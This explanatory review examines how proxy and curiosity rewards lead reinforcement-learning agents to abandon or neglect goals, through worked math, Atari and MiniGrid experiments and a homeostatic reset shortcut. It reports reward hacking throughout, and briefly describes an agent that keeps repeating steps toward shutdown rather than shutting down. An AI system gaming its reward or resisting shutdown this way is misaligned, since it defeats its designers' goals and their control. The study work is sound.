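If ε = 1/100 and M = 103, an agent that always moves spends on average 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 103 − 1 = 102 in those 102 steps, an average of exactly 1 per step.

The value of a state, V*, is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards under the best policy, beyond what it would earn at this average rate. Only differences in value matter, so the common state can count as 0. The instrumental goal then has a value of 100, because an agent already there avoids a 100-step wait in which each step earns 1 less than the average. The terminal goal has a value of 102, because it gives a reward of 103, which is 102 above the average of 1, and then returns the agent to the common state. The instrumental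 goal therefore has nearly the same value as the terminal goal, even though its true reward is −1.

Now suppose that the agent trains on a proxy reward r̂ that mixes the two. Marklund and colleagues say that r̂ conflates reward and value if

c r̂ + k = (1 − κ) r + κ V*

for some positive number c, some number k and some κ above 0 and at most 1. They write β for the degree of conflation, which is κ here because β already stands for the intrinsic coefficient. With κ = 0.05, the proxy is 95% true reward and 5% value. The numbers c and k allow for changes of scale and for adding the same amount to every state, neither of which affects the ranking of policies in an endless task.

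With c = 1 and k = 0, the proxy pays 0 in the common state, −1 + 101κ at the instrumental goal and 103 − κ at the terminal goal:

| κ | Proxy reward at the instrumental goal | Average proxy reward if always moving | Average proxy reward if staying at the instrumental goal | True average under the better-paid policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 4.05 | 1.05 | 4.05 | −1 |

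The best policy under the proxy changes at κ just under 0.02. Below that, the proxy does no harm, since the best policy is still to keep moving. Above it, the agent gets the most proxy reward by stopping at the instrumental goal, and its true average falls from 1 to −1, the lowest possible. At κ = 0.05, the agent does best by stopping there even though the proxy gives about 25 times as much reward at the terminal goal, because the terminal goal's reward arrives only once in about 102 steps, while the instrumental goal's arrives at every step.

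Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes this. Suppose that r̂ conflates reward and value to a degree of at least κ₀, a fixed number above 0, for every M and every ε between 0 and 1. Then for large enough M and small enough ε,

if π̂ ∈ arg max_π r̂_π, then r_π̂ = −1

where r̂_π is the average proxy reward of a policy π and r_π is its average true reward. In words, any policy that is best for the proxy is as bad as possible for the true goal. The proof works whenever ε < κ₀/3 and M > 9/κ₀². These bounds are cautious: for κ₀ = 0.05 they require M to be above 3,600, while in the worked case 103 is plenty. With ε fixed at 1/100, raising M lowers the switching point from about 2% towards 1%. Making the terminal goal harder to get back to lowers it further.

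### How value gets into the reward

Designers can cause conflation themselves by rewarding progress, as with the bicycle. Marklund and colleagues focus on rewards that software learns from human choices. Usually, a person compares two short clips of behavior, and the software looks for a reward function under which the chosen clips tend to contain more reward. But a person may prefer a clip because of where it seems to be heading.

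They model this by assuming that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state. If each comparison is between two single moves from the same state, and there are enough comparisons to connect all the states, the method learns the value function up to a constant, which corresponds to κ = 1. In the worked example, the proxy would give a reward of 100 per step for staying at the instrumental goal and about 2 per step for always moving. With ε = 1/100, the agent goes wrong once M exceeds about 1.01. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value instead. This is less extreme but not very reassuring, because even a little conflation makes the agent in the example go wrong.

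This theorem assumes a model of human choice and unlimited data. It shows that ordinary, sensible judgments could produce a harmful proxy even if no one is mistaken about what they want.

### When the example applies elsewhere

Marklund and colleagues prove Theorem 1 only for their three-state example and average reward. They leave a more general theorem to future work and say their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings.

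The restriction to average reward matters less if the agent is patient. With the proxy at κ = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent at the instrumental goal can expect 405 by staying there and 207 by always moving. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 41 and moving 104, so the agent goes on to the terminal goal. A short horizon helps this agent because the terminal goal is only one step away, but it would not help an agent find a distant one.

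Marklund and colleagues suggest looking in other environments for states with high reward that the agent can't visit often, and for states with high value but well below average reward that it can visit often.

The maze can meet both. Suppose that the robot returns to the start after each exit, needs T steps to get out, and earns a bonus b for each step in the cell next to the door. If it leaves every time, it earns 1 + b every T steps. If it stays by the door, it earns b at every step, which is more when

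b > 1/(T − 1)

For an exit 15 steps from the start, the threshold is about 0.07, the same as for the robot that restarts in a familiar place. For an exit 300 steps away, the threshold is only 0.0033, and designers are more likely to add a bonus in that maze.

Marklund and colleagues give a hypothetical example outside games, an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment might begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute and then build up to longer periods. If the software learns its reward from the choices of professional therapists, it may attach some reward to the one-minute exercise. It would then keep earning reward while a patient repeats the exercise, and stop earning it once the patient is cured and needs no more therapy. Marklund and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an agent whose task is to shut down. If steps towards shutdown earn reward, the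 agent may do better by staying on and repeating them.

### The ladder and the window

The closest thing to experimental evidence is *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. Instead, the agents trained on rewards predicted by a neural network, the reward model, which learned from comparisons between 1.7-second clips. Normally, the reward model kept learning from new comparisons while the agent trained.

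Ibarz and colleagues also took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model ought to make the task easier, and they did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. In the runs they plot for these three games, the predicted reward rose over time while the real score fell sharply. The agents had learned to score some points, then gave them up for behaviour with a higher predicted reward.

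Marklund and colleagues describe the behavior of two of these agents. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, a suspect hides at a window, and the agent moved left and right below the window instead of jumping up to catch him. Sometimes it jumped but missed. Marklund and colleagues attribute the misses to a separate flaw, a reward for almost catching the suspect.

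Both cases seem to fit the two conditions. The agent can stand on a ladder or pace under a window for as long as it likes. Neither action scores points in the game, but both keep the agent in a useful place if it intends to continue towards the goal. In the published version of their paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) add that a video of the *Montezuma's Revenge* agent shows a high predicted reward as the agent climbs the ladder.

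The other condition is less clear-cut. Marklund and colleagues say the agent can never return to the goal because completing the level ends the game. But Ibarz and colleagues hid the ends of episodes from their agents, in effect running each game as one continuous episode. For the agent, returning to the goal was probably slow rather than impossible, which is closer to the three-state example.

It is also doubtful that human foresight put the reward on the ladder. In most of these experiments, a program compared the clips and picked the one with the better true game reward. The frozen models probably came from such runs, because Ibarz and colleagues chose the best of several runs and had only one run per game with human annotators. The program used only the reward within each clip, so its choices involved no foresight. The reward model could still have learned to assign reward to the ladder,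 since each comparison covers a whole clip and doesn't specify which moment earned the points. In some runs, the software also automatically ranked clips of expert play above the agent's, and an expert has to climb the ladder too. These cases therefore support the claim that a reward on a means can trap an agent, but they are weak evidence for the account of how the reward got there.

Ibarz and colleagues do report trouble with human foresight elsewhere. Their annotators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created what they call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behavior instead of encouraging it to explore.

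Persistent reward hacking appeared only when the reward model was frozen. While the model was still learning, annotators could mark down a loop as soon as it became a noticeable part of the agent's behavior, and the loop stopped earning reward. Real scores still dropped temporarily in some of these runs while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. The correction also depends on annotators disliking the loop in a clip of under two seconds, and an agent near the top of a ladder can look as if it is about to do something useful.

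## What have curiosity-driven agents done instead of their task?

Curiosity-driven agents have switched TV channels, shot at walls, jumped back and forth over skulls and searched empty rooms when they were supposed to be reaching a goal. It is hard to say whether they had abandoned that goal, because many had never learned to reach it and some had already earned every reward they had learned to get.

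### The noisy TV

The noisy TV began as a thought experiment. An agent earns a bonus for failing to predict what it will see next, and it can press a button that switches a television to a random channel. With ten equally likely channels, even a perfect predictor can only give each one a probability of 1/10, so a bonus of −log p is 2.3 for every press, however long the agent trains.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* found no such problem in the games it covered, so it tested for the problem in a nine-room 3-D maze. The agent started in the first room and earned +1 for reaching a goal in the room farthest away. Agents with curiosity typically learned to reach the goal every time, while agents without it never found the goal. Adding a TV to the maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach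 the goal consistently after long training.

One of the two bonuses tested was ICM, which is designed to filter out anything that doesn't help identify the agent's last action. It doesn't filter out this TV, because a new picture on the screen is good evidence that the agent has just pressed the button.

Later accounts made the result sound stronger. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that such an agent would eventually stay in front of the TV forever. The experiment showed a long delay, which some agents overcame. It also didn't establish how much of the delay was due to curiosity. Random pictures might make a maze harder to learn for any agent, but the experiment couldn't test this on agents without curiosity, because they never found the goal even when there was no TV.

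Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, ran a version that allows the comparison. Their agents had two minutes to reach a goal in a randomly generated 3-D maze as many times as they could. Each visit earned +10 and moved the agent to a new random place. In the easiest of these mazes, agents learned well without any bonus. Savinov and colleagues then covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view with random images and averaged the scores over 30 runs:

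| What the TV shows | Score with no bonus | Score with ICM |
|---|---|---|
| No TV | 27.0 | 23.8 |
| New noise at every step | 11.6 | 7.7 |
| New noise when the agent presses a button | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| One of 30 pictures when the agent presses a button | 8.5 | 6.9 |

With the TV present, the curious agents scored 68% to 71% lower, but the agents without curiosity also scored 57% to 69% lower. Most of the drop therefore had a cause other than curiosity. Presumably the images hid part of the maze and made the rest harder to learn from.

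The same team found a clearer distraction that they had not planted, a gun included in the simulator's standard controls. In mazes where the agent started far from the goal, ICM agents kept firing at the walls until they ran out of ammunition, although shooting doesn't help them find the goal. Savinov and Lillicrap explain that the effect of a shot is predictable in principle but too hard for the agent's network to learn. These agents still scored 11.2, compared with 8.6 for agents with no bonus, though both scores varied a lot between runs.

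When Savinov and colleagues removed the goal, ICM agents covered less than half as much ground as agents that received no reward at all. Taking away the agents' gun made little difference to their coverage. Without it, they tended to get stuck close to walls with varied textures, perhaps because a small movement there changes the whole view.

Researchers still use noisy TVs to test curiosity methods meant to resist noise. In *CIG* (2026), for example, the floor of a grid world changes to random colors whenever the agent uses its "drop" action. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) puts a TV that the agent cannot control in one room of a small grid world. Agents with an RND bonus spent two to four times as long in that room as agents trained with a goal-directed method called SGCRL, even after they had discovered the goal. RND doesn't reward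 randomness itself, but a random image can still earn a bonus if it is new to RND's network. The TV lowered the success rate by only about 11% for RND and 8% for SGCRL.

### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues noticed another habit in RND agents playing *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent would often collect all the points it could get reliably, then stay near something dangerous. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behavior in *Pitfall!*, another Atari game.

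One tentative explanation for why the agent played with danger is that dangerous states are hard to reach, so they stay rare in its experience and keep earning a bonus. In a plot of one episode, many of the peaks in the bonus came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy or lost a life, which fits this explanation. The agent also risked little, because its intrinsic return continued past game over.

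The agents began dancing when, by their own estimates, they could not reliably get any more points, so this was mostly not goal abandonment. They averaged 8,152 points, above the human average of 4,753. To finish the first level, a player has to reach a room behind two locked doors, but there are only four keys for six doors. The player must therefore walk past easier doors that would give points at once, which the RND agents rarely did. Burda and colleagues give no figures for how long the dancing lasted or how it affected the agents' scores.

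A different bonus in the same experiments did lower the score. Burda and colleagues rewarded agents for failing to predict the next observation and kept the rest of the RND method unchanged. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not reliably predict which room it would be in next. It averaged 400 points, while agents with no bonus averaged 2,497.

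A similar agent could evidently earn those points, so the bonus probably explains the loss. We would need an earlier checkpoint to show that the agent in the doorway could once earn them too. But in *Venture*, the same bonus raised the average score from 0 to 1,712.

### What a bonus changes in a grid world

In *Minding Motivation* (2025), Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues tried to measure how much a bonus changes an agent's behavior. They used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and looked for maps that agents can learn without a bonus, so they would have normal behavior to compare with. The agent sees a 7-by-7 patch of squares. It earns a reward only when it succeeds, and a larger one if it succeeds sooner.

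The five maps were:

- Empty-16x16, where the agent crosses an empty room to the far corner;
- DoorKey-8x8 and the larger DoorKey-16x16, where it fetches a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal in the next room;
- RedBlueDoors-8x8, where it opens a red door and then a blue one;
- FourRooms, where it looks for a goal in four connected rooms, with the start and the goal in random places.

All agents trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. One group had no bonus, and three others had either a count bonus of 1/√N, a bonus for action entropy, or ICM. Three more groups combined these bonuses with a correction that in theory leaves the best policy unchanged. Each of the seven groups had ten runs per map. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tuned the intrinsic coefficient β by hand for each bonus and map, with values from one millionth to 1.

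They report training for 20.48 million frames in one place, 10 million in another and 2 million in a third. The smallest figure is probably right, because their settings list 16 copies of the game, 128 frames per round and 1,000 rounds, which multiply to 2.05 million. The study whose design they followed used 40 million frames.

The bonuses often helped. On DoorKey-8x8, two of the ten runs without a bonus never learned the task, which pulled the average reward for the ten down to about 0.78. Successful agents earned about 0.95, and agents with bonuses generally reached that level sooner. On RedBlueDoors, two runs without a bonus failed again, while all ten runs with the count bonus and all ten with ICM succeeded. The entropy bonus led to a poor policy there. On DoorKey-16x16, only agents with a count bonus learned the task, in four of ten runs without the correction and six of ten with it.

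FourRooms was the exception. On average, every group with a bonus except the corrected entropy group earned less than the agents without one, though the count bonus group earned only slightly less.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues ran the agents for 5,000 steps on one layout and mapped where they spent their time. Agents without a bonus had learned to go from room to room, usually by the shorter route to the goal. Agents with an entropy bonus searched too much within rooms. ICM agents spent long periods in the starting room and its neighbors, so they seldom found the room with the goal. Agents with the corrected count bonus explored the other three rooms and hardly went near the goal, even though the correction is supposed to protect the task.

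Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest that the bonuses distracted the agents, and call this reward hacking. But they mapped the agents' movement at only two points, 5% of the way through training and at the end. At the 5% point, most agents on FourRooms had barely left the starting room. Rewards on FourRooms were also only around 0.6, compared with nearly 0.9 in the earlier study. These agents may never have learned to find the goal reliably, in which case they did not abandon it.

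### Measuring the difference

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also put a number on the change in behavior, which they call policy divergence. They count how many steps an agent with a bonus spends on each square, do the same for an agent without one, and add up the differences:

D = (1/N) Σ |S(i,j) − S′(i,j)|

Here S(i,j) and S′(i,j) are the two agents' counts for the square at position (i,j), and N is the number of steps, 5,000. The result is averaged over ten layouts. D is 0 if both agents spend the same amount of time on each square and 2 if they never use the same square. Half of D is the share of its time that one agent would have to spend elsewhere to match the other, so a D of 0.76 means 38%.

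| Map | Count | Count, corrected | Entropy | Entropy, corrected | ICM | ICM, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8x8 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Empty | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| FourRooms | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| RedBlueDoors | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

An agent can have a high divergence and still play well. Two agents that cross a room by equally short routes along opposite walls would have a divergence close to 2. On the Empty map, agents with the entropy bonus had one of the highest divergences, 0.77, because they took an almost perfect route more consistently than agents without a bonus.

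A more serious problem is that the table has no baseline. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues do not report the divergence between two agents that both trained without a bonus, and it could be large. On DoorKey-8x8, eight of the runs without a bonus succeeded and two failed, so a random pair has a 36% chance of containing one success and one failure. If each such pair had a divergence of 1 and the two agents in every other pair behaved identically, the average would be 0.36, which is higher than the 0.31 for ICM and close to most of the other values in that row. The differences on this map could therefore be mostly due to luck in training.

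The size of the bonuses is another reason to doubt that the agents on FourRooms were simply choosing whatever gave the most reward. The entropy bonus had a coefficient of 0.00001 there. With six possible actions, entropy is at most 2.6 bits, so the bonus added at most 0.00003 per step, hundreds of times less than the 0.01 needed to break even with a goal worth 1. The count bonus had a coefficient of 1, so a state gave a bonus of more than 0.01 until the agent had visited it 10,000 times. If the agents had been choosing the larger reward, those with the count bonus should have neglected the goal most. But they scored nearly as well as agents without a bonus, and better than those with the entropy bonus.

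(This assumes that the software applied the bonuses as described.) A tiny bonus could still affect what an agent learns early on. Some versions of PPO, including the one in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rescale the training signal in each batch to a standard size. Until such an agent finds the goal, the bonus is its only reward, so rescaling can make even a bonus of one millionth influence learning. The agent could then learn worse behavior, even though searching would never earn it more reward than finishing the task.

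### Hesitant and reckless agents

Rosser, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of Strangely Behaving Intelligent Agents to Determine Human Intervention*, tried to make curious agents misbehave. They used three environments that come with the Unity game engine. In PushBlock, the agent pushes a block onto a target. In Hallway, it goes to the goal whose color matches a block it has seen. In Pyramids, the hardest of the three, it presses a switch that makes a pyramid appear, knocks it over, and moves to a golden brick that falls from the top.

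Rosser and colleagues trained agents with ICM for 150,000 steps in eight cases per environment. The cases combined different strengths of curiosity, from zero to far above the recommended maximum, with different rewards and penalties. They then watched each trained agent for periods of one to five minutes. They describe some Hallway agents as aloof, timid or hesitant, and some Pyramids agents as reckless. PushBlock agents seemed little affected, probably because the task is so simple.

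They scored the agents with a goal-to-collision ratio,

G/(G + C + 0.001)

where G is the number of goals reached and C is the number of collisions. The 0.001 only prevents division by zero. An agent that reaches seven goals and has three collisions scores 0.70. But the ratio takes no account of how much an agent gets done. An agent that reaches a single goal without touching anything scores 0.999, while one that reaches 40 goals with ten collisions scores 0.80. A timid agent can therefore look excellent.

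Rosser and colleagues conclude that agents learn unwanted behavior when their curiosity is extremely strong. But they varied the rewards and penalties along with curiosity, so they can't isolate its effect. A large penalty could make an agent hesitant or reckless even without curiosity. They also trained only one network for each case, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of what they saw.

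An agent that dithers after 150,000 steps may also just not have learned the task yet. In the second half of the same study, Rosser and colleagues trained modified agents for much longer, and it took about two million steps to reach a high, stable reward in PushBlock. Collisions don't necessarily mean that an agent is neglecting its task either, since the environments' standard rewards don't penalize them. Some of the modified agents, which trained under different reward rules, had almost no collisions in PushBlock and Hallway.

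### Watching the flowers

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behavior, most of them directly from the researchers involved. One comes from Peter Whidden's work on an agent that plays *Pokémon Red*, an adventure game where a player may take tens of thousands of actions before earning a significant reward.

Whidden first tried a novelty bonus based on the screen. The software compared each new screen with a store of shrunken screenshots. If none was similar enough, it rewarded the agent and added the new image to the store. This quickly got the agent out of the room where the game begins, but the agent then stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and other characters walked about. The movement kept producing new combinations that the software counted as new screens, so the agent could earn more reward by standing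 there than by traveling to the next town. When Whidden raised how different a screen had to be to count as new, the agent explored the rest of the map.

The fix worked, which is good evidence that the animations were holding the agent back. It doesn't show that the agent had abandoned a goal, because Whidden doesn't say that the agent could already make the journey. This reward was also the first that Whidden implemented, and if it was the only one at that stage, the agent had no extrinsic reward to neglect.

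The collection is less useful for agents that keep moving, because its clearest examples were pursuing rewards that people had written by hand, like the boat in CoastRunners. In an early version of a hide-and-seek game, the playing area had no edges, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran backward with it forever so that the seekers never saw them. The hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight. The *NetHack* agents that stayed on the early levels to kill monsters were also pursuing the game's own points.

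In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, agents played the Atari game *Pong* for curiosity alone. Their episodes kept getting longer after their scores had leveled off, because they were prolonging the rallies instead of winning points. With curious agents on both sides, the rallies eventually became so long that the game software malfunctioned. These agents had never received a reward for winning, so they had no designed goal to abandon.

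### Distraction, lingering and over-exploration

These cases fall into three groups, which differ in what the agent gives up and in what a designer could do about it.

An agent is distracted when something specific supplies the bonus and keeps it from its task. The TV, the gun, the animated flowers and the doorway between two rooms are all examples. A designer can sometimes remove the source, but the agent may find another. When the ICM agents lost their gun, they turned to the textures on the walls.

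Lingering starts after the agent has collected the rewards it knows how to get. The dancing RND agents are the main example. Lingering does little harm if the agent has nothing better to do, but it could be a serious problem in a task where time matters or damage is real. It may also mean that the agent needs more skill rather than a smaller bonus.

An agent that over-explores keeps visiting places when it would do better to use what it has already found. The agents on FourRooms seemed to do this, although poor learning could also explain their behavior. The designer has no single object to remove and so has to change the exploration bonus itself.

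In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), raising the weight of a novelty bonus by a factor of 10 to 100 let agents reach their best performance quickly in hard Atari games, but could make them less stable and worse in the long run. The paper also notes that agents with a bonus seem never to stop exploring. It describes this as partly a strength, because different runs kept making progress at very different times.

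Savinov and colleagues built the clearest example of an agent that moves around too much. It got a bonus for covering as much ground as possible, measured from its true position, so watching a TV or firing a gun could not earn the bonus. In the hard mazes, it scored 54.3, compared with 8.6 for agents with no bonus. But in an easier task, where it had one minute to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, it scored 8.97, about 5% below the 9.41 scored without a bonus. Videos showed that it sometimes ran around excessively and missed some of the good objects. It still collected most of them, so it was plainly able to do the task.

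## Can an agent abandon the goal when each reward looks sound?

The break-even bonus shows which policy earns the most, but training doesn't always find that policy. The clearest examples are in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, where Chase Metoyer gave agents a homeostatic reward and an action that reset their needs.

### A reward with a ceiling

Metoyer trained PPO agents on two MiniGrid tasks. DoorKey-8x8 has a limit of 640 steps. In KeyCorridorS3R1, the agent has 270 steps to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. An agent that succeeds at step t receives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T, where T is the step limit, so the reward for a quick solution is nearly 1.

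The agent also has three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each is a number h between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows by a small amount g at every step. A new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up an object brings the need to grasp down to zero, and opening or closing a door does the same for the need to open. The sum of the squared needs is called the drive, D, and the agent earns whatever it takes off the drive:

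D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

r_int = D(before) − D(after)

The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Picking up the key early lowers it by about 0.25, and the agent gets that much reward. While the needs grow, the drive rises and the agent loses reward.

Without discounting, these gains and losses add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, which can't be more than 0.75. With discounting, the total over an episode of T steps is

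G_int = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2) D_(T−1)) − γ^(T−1) D_T

Every term after D₀ is subtracted and D is never negative, so an agent that fails the task can still earn at most 0.75.

The reset was MiniGrid's "done" action, which normally does nothing in these tasks. Metoyer made it set all three needs to zero, so using it at the start of an episode earns the full 0.75 at once. The agent can still solve the task afterwards, and the best policy both uses the reset and solves the task. On 200 sampled layouts of each task, Metoyer found that an agent could always earn at least 1.46 by using the reset once or twice and taking the shortest solution.

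(That calculation came after the experiments, and it assumes that the agent knows the whole layout. The real agents saw only a 7-by-7 patch. But agents without the reset learned to solve DoorKey in about 20 steps, so a nearly ideal solution was within their reach.)

### What the reset did

Each agent trained for 2 million steps. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent's success rate averaged at least 90% over the last tenth of training. The DoorKey runs covered two growth rates, with and without advantage normalization, PPO's rescaling of the training signal in each batch. There were 20 runs per setting:

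| Task and setting | Solved with task reward only | Solved with needs, no reset | Solved with needs and reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, g = 1/160, normalized | 11 | 20 | 1 |
| DoorKey, g = 1/40, normalized | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| DoorKey, g = 1/160, not normalized | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DoorKey, g = 1/40, not normalized | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor, g = 1/160, normalized | 20 | 20 | 0 |

(The needs play no part in the runs with task reward only, so the two growth rates share those results.)

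On DoorKey, the reset cut the number of solved runs from 71 out of 80 to 2. The homeostatic reward had helped greatly at the slower growth rate, but once agents could satisfy their needs with the reset, they did worse than agents with no intrinsic reward, at least in the normalized runs.

In the follow-up paper, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer writes that these agents learned to press the reset and stopped solving the task. The original data show less purposeful behavior. The agents' choices stayed close to random, with a typical action entropy of 2.66 to 2.79 bits, out of a maximum of 2.81 for seven actions. An agent acting at random would press the reset on 14% of its steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6% or 10% of steps at the slower growth rate, and on 27% or 19% at the faster rate. The agents usually picked up the key but rarely opened the door.

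Most of these agents had never learned the task either. Of the 80 DoorKey agents with a reset, 79 reached the goal at least once, and 77 of those ended up failing. Metoyer predicted that at least a fifth of the 77 would have partly learned the task before getting worse. Only seven had, with peak success rates of 10% to 20%. The reset had stopped the failing agents from learning to reach the goal reliably, so they had not abandoned it in the sense used for the maze robot.

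### How training settles on a worse-paid habit

Metoyer offers an explanation but didn't test it. An agent acting at random presses the reset about 91 times in 640 steps, which keeps its needs low enough to collect most of the intrinsic reward before it has learned anything. The trained agents collected 93% to 96% of the maximum. Each press also has an immediate effect, whereas the goal is far away and the agent seldom reaches it.

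Failure then leaves the agent with fewer successes to learn from. An agent that nearly always runs out of time gets through only about 3,200 episodes in 2 million steps. If it succeeds in 2% of them, it reaches the goal about 60 times. An agent that solves the task in 20 steps could reach it tens of thousands of times.

The reward formula suggests another cause: the reset nearly eliminates the reward for useful steps. Without the reset, picking up the key and opening the door earn about 0.25 each, which guides the agent towards the goal. But an agent acting at random presses the reset about every seven steps. In seven steps at g = 1/160, a need grows from 0 to only 0.044, so picking up the key at that point earns 0.002.

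This could fully explain the unnormalized DoorKey runs, because agents with only the task reward never learned there either. It can't fully explain the normalized runs, because in KeyCorridor every agent with only the task reward learned the task and no agent with the reset did. Something about the reset must have interfered with learning. Metoyer suggests that frequent small rewards set the scale when PPO rescales each batch, so the rare goal reward counts for less.

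Penalizing the agent for pressing reset led it to solve the task again. At g = 1/160 with normalization, a penalty of 0.01 per press raised the number of solved runs from 1 to 3 out of 20, and a penalty of 0.1 raised it to 20. Metoyer had predicted only 3 at the higher penalty. A rough calculation makes the result less surprising. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 0.1, an agent that presses at random loses about 1.4 over an episode, more than the 0.75 it can gain. With a penalty of 0.01, it loses only 0.14.

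The simplest explanation for bad habits is that the agent finds the shortcut before the goal and gets stuck. Metoyer tested this explanation on a different habit, which appeared without the reset when needs grew quickly. Some agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again to relieve the need to grasp. This happened in 9 of 20 agents at g = 1/40 and in 18 of 20 at g = 1/30.

At g = 1/20, the agents that repeatedly picked up the key averaged a total discounted reward of −0.94, while solving the task could earn at least 0.97 on every layout tested. Standing still would earn about −2.1 by the reward formula. Repeatedly picking up the key was therefore better than doing nothing, and training could have led the agents to this habit in small steps without ever leading them to the goal.

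Metoyer started some agents in the goal room early in training, which should have helped if the problem was that agents found the habit before the goal. However, 10 of 20 still developed the habit, compared with 9 of 20 without this help. With advantage normalization turned off, none of 60 agents had the habit, compared with 27 of 60 with it on. In KeyCorridor, agents also went through a phase of repeated pick-ups, but they later stopped, and all of them solved the task.

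A case from *Minecraft* suggests that the agent needs to know how to reach the better reward, not just that it exists. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that OpenAI trained first on videos of human play and then on rewards for obtaining items. The agent found a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted. This earned the reward for that item, but the item was useless, so the agent couldn't make the tools that would have earned more reward.

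An agent trained only on the opening minutes of human games, where players reliably craft basic tools, avoided this trap. Once an agent could reach the more valuable items often enough, it gave up the glitch, because using it lost it more reward later than it gained immediately. The reward in this case was extrinsic, but the result may explain why Metoyer's goal-room test failed, since an agent that starts beside the goal still doesn't learn how to get through the locked door.

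### Rewards found by search

Metoyer designed the first homeostatic reward by hand, so a better reward might have avoided the failure. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) offers a theory of what "better" means, which distinguishes between the reward that an agent learns from and the fitness by which its designer judges it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to grasp objects. Its reward might combine the gripper's distance from the object, whether the two touch, and the object's height, but the designer cares about how reliably the robot picks things up.

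The best reward for an agent A is then

r* = arg max E[F(h)]

where h is the agent's whole history as it learns from the reward r in an environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The average E covers all the environments in which the agent is supposed to do well, and the maximum is over a chosen set of reward functions. The best reward can differ from the fitness because real agents have limited time, memory and data. As *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) puts it, a good intrinsic reward can help to make up for those limits.

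Singh, Lewis and Barto tested this with an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, so thirst added a penalty of 0.04.

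Only a narrow range of thirst penalties beat the best reward based on food alone. Some reward functions made drinking so rewarding that the agent stayed free of thirst for much longer but had low fitness. In a longer paper the next year, Singh and colleagues concluded that no sharp computational line separates intrinsic from extrinsic rewards, and that some rewards are just more directly connected to success than others.

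Metoyer's follow-up used this approach. It kept the homeostatic form but had four needs, tied to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. Each need had a weight, an amount of relief and a growth rate, so there were twelve numbers to choose. A candidate's fitness was its agents' success rate, averaged over all of training on two tasks, DoorKey-8x8 and UnlockPickup, with three runs on each.

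One search, CMA-ES, tried ten candidate rewards at a time and shifted the next ten towards those that did well. The other picked candidates at random, and each search tried 120. Metoyer then trained new agents on the top three rewards from each search and kept the best reward from each. The CMA-ES reward, E, had positive weights on all four needs. It rewarded the first pick-up, the first drop and the first door or box of each episode, and only its need for new views grew back. The random-search reward, R, slightly penalized drops.

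The final test also included KeyCorridorS3R2, a task that neither search had used. The table gives the average success rate over training, with the number of solved runs out of 20 in brackets:

| Reward added to the task reward | DoorKey-8x8 | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridorS3R2 (not used in the search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 (8) | 0.003 (0) | 0.004 (0) |
| Novelty bonus | 0.60 (17) | 0.006 (0) | 0.06 (0) |
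| R | 0.87 (20) | 0.29 (3) | 0.30 (0) |
| E | 0.84 (20) | 0.35 (8) | 0.46 (4) |
| The earlier, hand-designed reward | 0.90 (20) | 0.07 (1) | 0.77 (20) |

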